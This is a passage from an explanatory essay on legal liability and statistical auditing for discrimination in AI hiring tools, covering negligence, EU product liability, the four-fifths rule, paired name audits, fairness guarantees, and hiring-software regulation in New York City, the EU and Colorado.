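Negligence comes closest of any branch of law to a test of what a careful person should have foreseen. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused them harm. The harm must be of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable, and what the defendant actually foresaw does not decide this.

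The harm need not be foreseeable in detail. In 1958, post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but a careful person would have expected a child to get burned somehow, and in 1963 the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. Similarly, if a vendor could foresee that names would affect its rankings, not knowing which group would lose would be a poor defence.

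An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed a rough test of reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is required if its cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B<P\times L$$

Suppose a name audit costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of preventing $1 million in lost wages. The expected saving is $100,000, so skipping the audit would be careless. The test is much less helpful for a form of discrimination that nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate $P$.

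But a rejected applicant would probably lose before a court reached that question. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and courts are reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, such as losing a chance at a job. They do make exceptions. In 1994, for example, the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference for a former employee. A vendor that scores applicants has a similar influence over their prospects, but it usually has no previous relationship with them.

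David Oppenheimer, an American law professor, proposed in 1993 that employers should be liable for negligent discrimination if they fail to prevent discrimination they should have expected. Applicants would have to show that the discrimination was foreseeable, but not that it was intended. Disparate impact claims already require neither. American courts have not adopted Oppenheimer's proposal as a general rule.

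### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for harm from defects.

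Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial loss should not trigger liability on their own, so an applicant who is rejected for a job because of a biased ranking has no claim under it. If the rejection caused a recognized psychological illness, the applicant would still have to prove that the software was unsafe, which would be difficult.

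Suppose a diagnostic network misses pneumonia more often in Black patients than in white patients, and a Black patient becomes seriously ill because of a missed diagnosis. Because the illness is a physical injury, the patient could sue the manufacturer if the network was defective. The network's opacity can help the patient, because a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury if the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

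The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product on the market or while the product was still under its control. The standard is objective, so what the manufacturer itself knew does not matter. Member states may withdraw the defence in some circumstances.

For an opaque model, whether the defence succeeds depends on what counts as the defect. If the defect is that the network misses pneumonia more often in one group, the manufacturer could have discovered it by comparing error rates, even if nobody knew the cause. The defence should therefore rarely succeed when an ordinary test would have revealed the defect.

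The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission said the rules would make compensation easier to obtain in cases such as discrimination in recruitment, but claimants would still have had to establish fault.

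In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Rejected applicants in the EU must therefore rely mainly on equality law, which does not require intent or foresight but gives them no general right to see how the software ranked them.

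## Can testing take the place of understanding?

Testing can take the place of understanding for some purposes. An employer can find out whether its software shortlists fewer women, or whether changing the name on a résumé changes the result, without knowing what any coordinate of the embedding means. But a test covers only the groups and situations that someone thought to try, and a rejected applicant can't learn the reason from group averages.

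Medicine often relies on testing without understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about careful trials of a medical AI system than about explanations of it. Human recruiters' decisions are also hard to explain, and they are harder to test than software's, because a recruiter may notice the same résumé under a different name, while software can score it a thousand times. Discrimination law leaves room for relying on tests, since a claimant can establish a disparate impact from selection figures without explaining its cause.

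### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test comes from guidelines on employee selection that US federal agencies published in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The guidelines generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose software shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, so the software fails the test. It would have passed if it had shortlisted 36 women, because their rate would then have been 24% and the ratio 0.8.

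The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. In the earlier example of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the software shortlisted 10% of the men and 8% of the women. That ratio is exactly 0.8, so the software passes, even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.84, but women are four times as likely to be rejected.

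### How a small sample misses a real gap

Suppose a system shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women in the long run, and an auditor looks at 50 of each. In about 30% of such samples, the women's rate will by chance be at least 0.8 times the men's, and the system will pass. A standard significance test would detect the gap only about 21% of the time. The auditor would need about 300 men and 300 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

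Small samples also cause false alarms. If the system shortlists 25% of both men and women in the long run, its results for 50 men and 50 women will still break the four-fifths rule about half the time, sometimes at the expense of men and sometimes of women. An employer can therefore learn little from its figures for a single vacancy. Pooling many vacancies gives a larger sample but may hide a problem that affects only one kind of job.

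### Changing only the name

A paired test, such as the name audits described earlier, compares two versions of each résumé and yields more information from the same number of résumés than a comparison of selection rates does.

Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 résumés twice, once with men's names and once with women's. Résumés above a fixed cutoff go to a recruiter, and 100 get through with men's names and 80 with women's. If these were 2,000 unrelated applicants, a gap of that size could easily be chance. But the auditor can compare the two results for each résumé, and finds that 25 got through only with a man's name and 5 only with a woman's. If the gender of the name made no difference, a résumé whose result changed would be equally likely to get through with either name, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen about 3 times in 10,000.

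The test is also cheap. At OpenAI's price for its smaller model, embedding 1,000 two-page résumés with 100 names each costs about $3.

A paired test shows that the name caused the change, but it cannot detect the effect of anything the two versions share. If the software marks down a career break, both versions lose the same amount. A comparison of real men and women could detect that penalty, because more women take career breaks, but it could not easily separate the penalty from differences in qualifications. An employer therefore needs both kinds of test.

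### Steady scores and moving ranks

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe an automated paired audit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. For each of five jobs, language models wrote 100 résumés with no personal details, then made nine more versions of each that suggested things like a different sex, age, commute or disability. An embedding model ranked the résumés by cosine similarity to the job description.

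The audit calculated nine measures for each of the ten versions, or 90 results. Of these, 86 passed, four were marked for investigation and none failed. The average score changed by at most 0.0074, against a limit of 0.02. But résumés moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, depending on the version. One version, which suggested an older woman with a disability, exceeded the limit of 5 places. An audit of scores alone would have missed this. The other three warnings concerned how well the system ranked suitable candidates, and one of them was for the résumés with no personal details.

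The changes in rank are weak evidence of discrimination. Any rewording changes the rank of some résumés, and Yashwant and colleagues did not compare the changes they found with the effect of harmless edits. Each version also changed several characteristics at once, so nobody can tell whether age, sex or disability was responsible. They ran the experiment only once and say it needs repeating before anyone relies on such results.

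A more serious weakness of the design is that the software ranked each version only against résumés with the same treatment, so women competed only with women. Suppose the software took 0.015 off every woman's score. The change would be within the limit of 0.02, and the women's order would stay the same, so every measure of rank would show no change. In a real pool of men and women, many women could lose their places. The audit's version of the four-fifths rule would not detect this, because it compares who stays in the top ten of each separate list, not how many men and women would be selected from a shared list.

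The choice of denominator can also make a change look small. Yashwant and colleagues report that at most 3.2% of résumés moved into or out of the top ten, but most of the 100 résumés were never close to the cutoff. Of those originally in the top ten, up to 16% dropped out.

The multilingual dataset by Jouanneau and colleagues avoids the problem of separate lists. The software ranks the masculine and feminine versions of a freelancer's profile one at a time against the same unchanged competitors, so a penalty applied equally to every woman still lowers each woman's rank.

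They measure the average shift, its direction, and how often both versions reach the top ten when at least one does. Each measure can mislead without the others. In English, Qwen3's shifts almost all favoured the feminine version but were tiny. In Spanish, Arctic Embed 2 leaned only slightly overall, yet both versions reached the top ten in just 53% of cases where either did.

A model can also do well on the test for the wrong reason. The smallest Arctic model kept both versions in the Spanish top ten every time, but Jouanneau and colleagues suspect that this English-focused model may be insensitive to Spanish grammar. They also warn that developers might train future models on the published dataset, which would inflate those models' results. They add that the test is not an audit or a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act.

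### Algorithms that can refuse to return a model

Audits usually take place after a model has been built. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) builds the test into training. The user chooses a measure of unfairness and a limit, and the algorithm returns a model only if the data gives enough confidence that the model stays within that limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

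A simple example shows why good data is not enough. Applicants in group A have an average aptitude of 1, and those in group B have an average of −1. Each person's résumé quality equals their aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction of aptitude is two-thirds of résumé quality, which averages 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B. This underrates group A by 0.33 on average and overrates group B by the same amount, even though the groups are the same size and the algorithm never sees which group anyone belongs to. More data would not help.

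The guarantee has this form:

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a$ is the algorithm and $a(D)$ is the model it returns. The function $g$ is positive when the model's unfairness exceeds the limit, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of that happening. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit.

The algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate model and the other to test it. The test calculates the largest unfairness that is plausible given the data and rejects the model if that exceeds the limit.

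Suppose an employer wants the shortlisting rates of men and women to differ by no more than 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and sets aside $n$ people of each sex for the test. One simple method, based on a result called Hoeffding's inequality, adds this margin to the observed gap:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the margin is 3.0 points, so a model with an observed gap of 1 point passes with a total of 4.0. With 1,000 of each, the margin is 9.4 points, so even a model with no observed gap fails. If the software shortlists around 10% of applicants, less strict statistical methods would reduce the 9.4-point margin to about 2.6 points, but Thomas and colleagues point out that such methods make the guarantee approximate.

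They tried this on the records of 43,303 university students, predicting grades from entrance exam scores. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Two versions of their own algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of a grade point of each other, with about 95% probability.

The test uses only a model's outputs, so an employer could apply it to a ranking model built on embeddings that nobody can read. But the guarantee covers only the kind of unfairness the user specified, and only a single run. If a vendor tried 20 unfair models, each with a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. The employer also needs another way to choose applicants in case the algorithm returns nothing.

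#### When the applicants change

The guarantee assumes that future applicants will resemble those in the data. Suppose a system shortlists 10% of men, 14% of women under 40 and 6% of women 40 and over. If half the women who apply are under 40, women's overall rate is also 10%, and the system looks fair. If the employer then advertises somewhere new and 90% of the women who apply are 40 or over, women's rate falls to 6.8% and the same system fails the four-fifths rule.

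*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) found that such changes often invalidate earlier guarantees, and extended the method to allow for them. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the extended method needs the future proportions of each group, or at least a range for them. An employer might be able to estimate a range for age, but would find it harder for a characteristic that applicants rarely disclose. The method also deals only with changes in the mix of groups, so it would not cover changes in the text itself, such as those that occur when people start using chatbots to write their résumés.

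*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) takes a more general approach and calculates how much less fair a model could become if the data changes by no more than a given amount. In one example, a model that predicts income from 2014 data on US states may become both less fair and less accurate when applied to 2018 data. Someone still has to choose the limit on the change, so none of these methods removes the need to test again.

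### What the law requires

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios like those in the four-fifths rule by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require testing for bias by age or disability.

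If a tool gives scores without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This could miss a gap among the highest scorers. If 50% of men and 50% of women score above the median, the ratio between the groups is 1, even if 14% of the men and 6% of the women are in the top tenth.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with bad audit results also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since publishing them could invite a lawsuit.

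In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years.

#### The European Union

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, examine the training data for possible bias, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under strict conditions, the provider may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Employers must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell candidates about its use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December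 2027.

The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and providers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance. Much will therefore depend on technical standards and on how closely regulators check the documents.

#### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

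Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The replacement law focuses on informing people. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* says that an organization must give notice when it uses automated technology that materially influences a decision about, for example, a job. If the outcome is unfavourable, the organization must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and tell people how to ask for more information, correct inaccurate data and request a human review. Colorado has thus moved from a duty that would have encouraged testing towards one that requires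 explanation. Its other discrimination laws still apply.

### What nobody thought to test

Even a large audit can have too few people to compare every combination of traits. Two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, two age groups and two disability statuses make 56 combinations. With 5,000 applicants, each combination has an average of 89 people, far fewer than the 300 needed in the earlier example. If an auditor tests all 56 at the usual 5% level, about three will appear significant by chance. Auditors can correct for this, as Yashwant and colleagues did, but the correction makes real gaps harder to detect.

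An auditor can also test the right people and still get the wrong answer if the test data has the same flaw as the training data. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, discusses a neural network that did very well in tests at predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk. Researchers also trained a less accurate model that people could read, and discovered that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had good outcomes in the data because hospitals had routinely put them in intensive care. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and sending such patients home could have killed them.

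More test data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the network's predictions matched what had happened. A doctor who read the rule could see at once that it was dangerous. Someone could have tested asthma patients separately and questioned the result, but nobody did until they read the other model. The researchers also worried that the network had learned other patterns that were missing from the readable model.

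Accuracy tests in hiring have the same weakness. A model may correctly predict who will succeed only because it has learned whom biased managers favour, as in Kelly-Lyth's example of fast promotion.

### A reason for one person

An audit might establish that a system shortlists men and women at equal rates. That finding does not explain why the system rejected a particular woman, and some laws entitle people to such an explanation.

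In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, though the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. These reasons are easy to identify when the lender scores applicants with a table of points. If an applicant got 5 points for length of employment when successful applicants typically got 20, and scored about as well as them on everything else, length of employment is the principal reason. No general federal law gives rejected job applicants a similar right.

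The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more kinds of decision. When a significant decision is fully automated, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result.

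The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. So an employer could not meet its duty to explain by sending a rejected applicant 1,536 numbers. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

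The ruling was about credit, but the right it interprets also covers hiring. If software rejects 450 of 500 applicants before anyone reads their applications, those rejections look fully automated. A recruiter's signature may not change this, because the court decided in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

### What could an embedding-based system truthfully say?

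An employer could truthfully tell an applicant that the software compared the text of her résumé with the advertisement, that she ranked 62nd, and that a recruiter read only the top 50. This describes the procedure but gives no reason for her rank.

The employer could also change her résumé and score it again, which is the kind of explanation the court suggested. Suppose the cutoff is 0.730 and she scored 0.724. These are invented results:

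| Change to the résumé | New score |
|---|---|
| Mention the payroll program named in the advertisement | 0.735 |
| Replace "bookkeeper" with "accountant" | 0.733 |
| Use a man's first name | 0.732 |
| Leave out softball | 0.731 |
| Replace line breaks with spaces | 0.731 |

Any one of these changes would have got her résumé to the recruiter. If the employer mentioned only the payroll program, its explanation would be true and might convince her, but she would not learn that a man's name would also have been enough. An honest explanation therefore has to include the results of tests on protected characteristics, even if they are embarrassing.

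Changing one thing at a time can also miss what affects the score. If a résumé shows in two places that the applicant is qualified, removing either may hardly change the score, while removing both lowers it a lot. An employer who tested only single changes might wrongly conclude that her qualification made no difference.

Other kinds of explanation carry more risk. The employer could list the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in her résumé, but their descriptions may be wrong, and the features do not account for the whole score. It could ask a language model to write a reason, but Karvonen and Marks found that such reasons did not mention race or gender even when changing the applicant's race or gender had reversed the decision. The employer should not say that she lacked experience unless it has checked that more experience would have raised her score.

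Testing can thus give one person a limited answer. The employer could score her résumé with 100 men's names and 100 women's names and tell her how often it reached the cutoff with each group. The results would be good evidence of whether her name kept her off the shortlist. They would not show whether similarity to an advertisement is a sensible way to choose an accountant. The employer has to justify that method in its own words.

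### Explanations lost between vendor and employer

The people who must give an explanation often do not have one. Strandburg describes large decision systems as dividing work among people who set the goals, people who turn them into criteria and people who apply the criteria to cases. Each group needs explanations from the others. When an organization buys its software, the data scientists who know how the model was trained usually work elsewhere and may know little about the job. The organization's own experts may know little about data, and confidentiality agreements can stop the two groups from sharing what they know.

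Like Kroll, Strandburg argues that people can explain much about an opaque system, including which parts of the decision they automated, what information goes into it, and how staff should combine the score with other evidence. They can also record where the training data came from and how they tested the model.

Having to write such explanations can improve the decisions, because people notice weak reasoning when they set it out. That benefit shrinks if the vendor knows its customers will never see the explanation. Strandburg writes mainly about government agencies, and thinks they should not sign agreements that keep summaries of the training data or test results secret. The training data itself should usually stay private, and some technical details might too.

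If an employer asks why its hiring software favours certain résumés, the vendor may have to ask the maker of the underlying embedding model, whose own contracts may forbid it to disclose some of its training data. Even if both companies refuse to answer, the employer can still learn something from a paired test, which requires only the ability to submit résumés and see the scores. Before buying the software, the employer should make sure the contract allows such testing.
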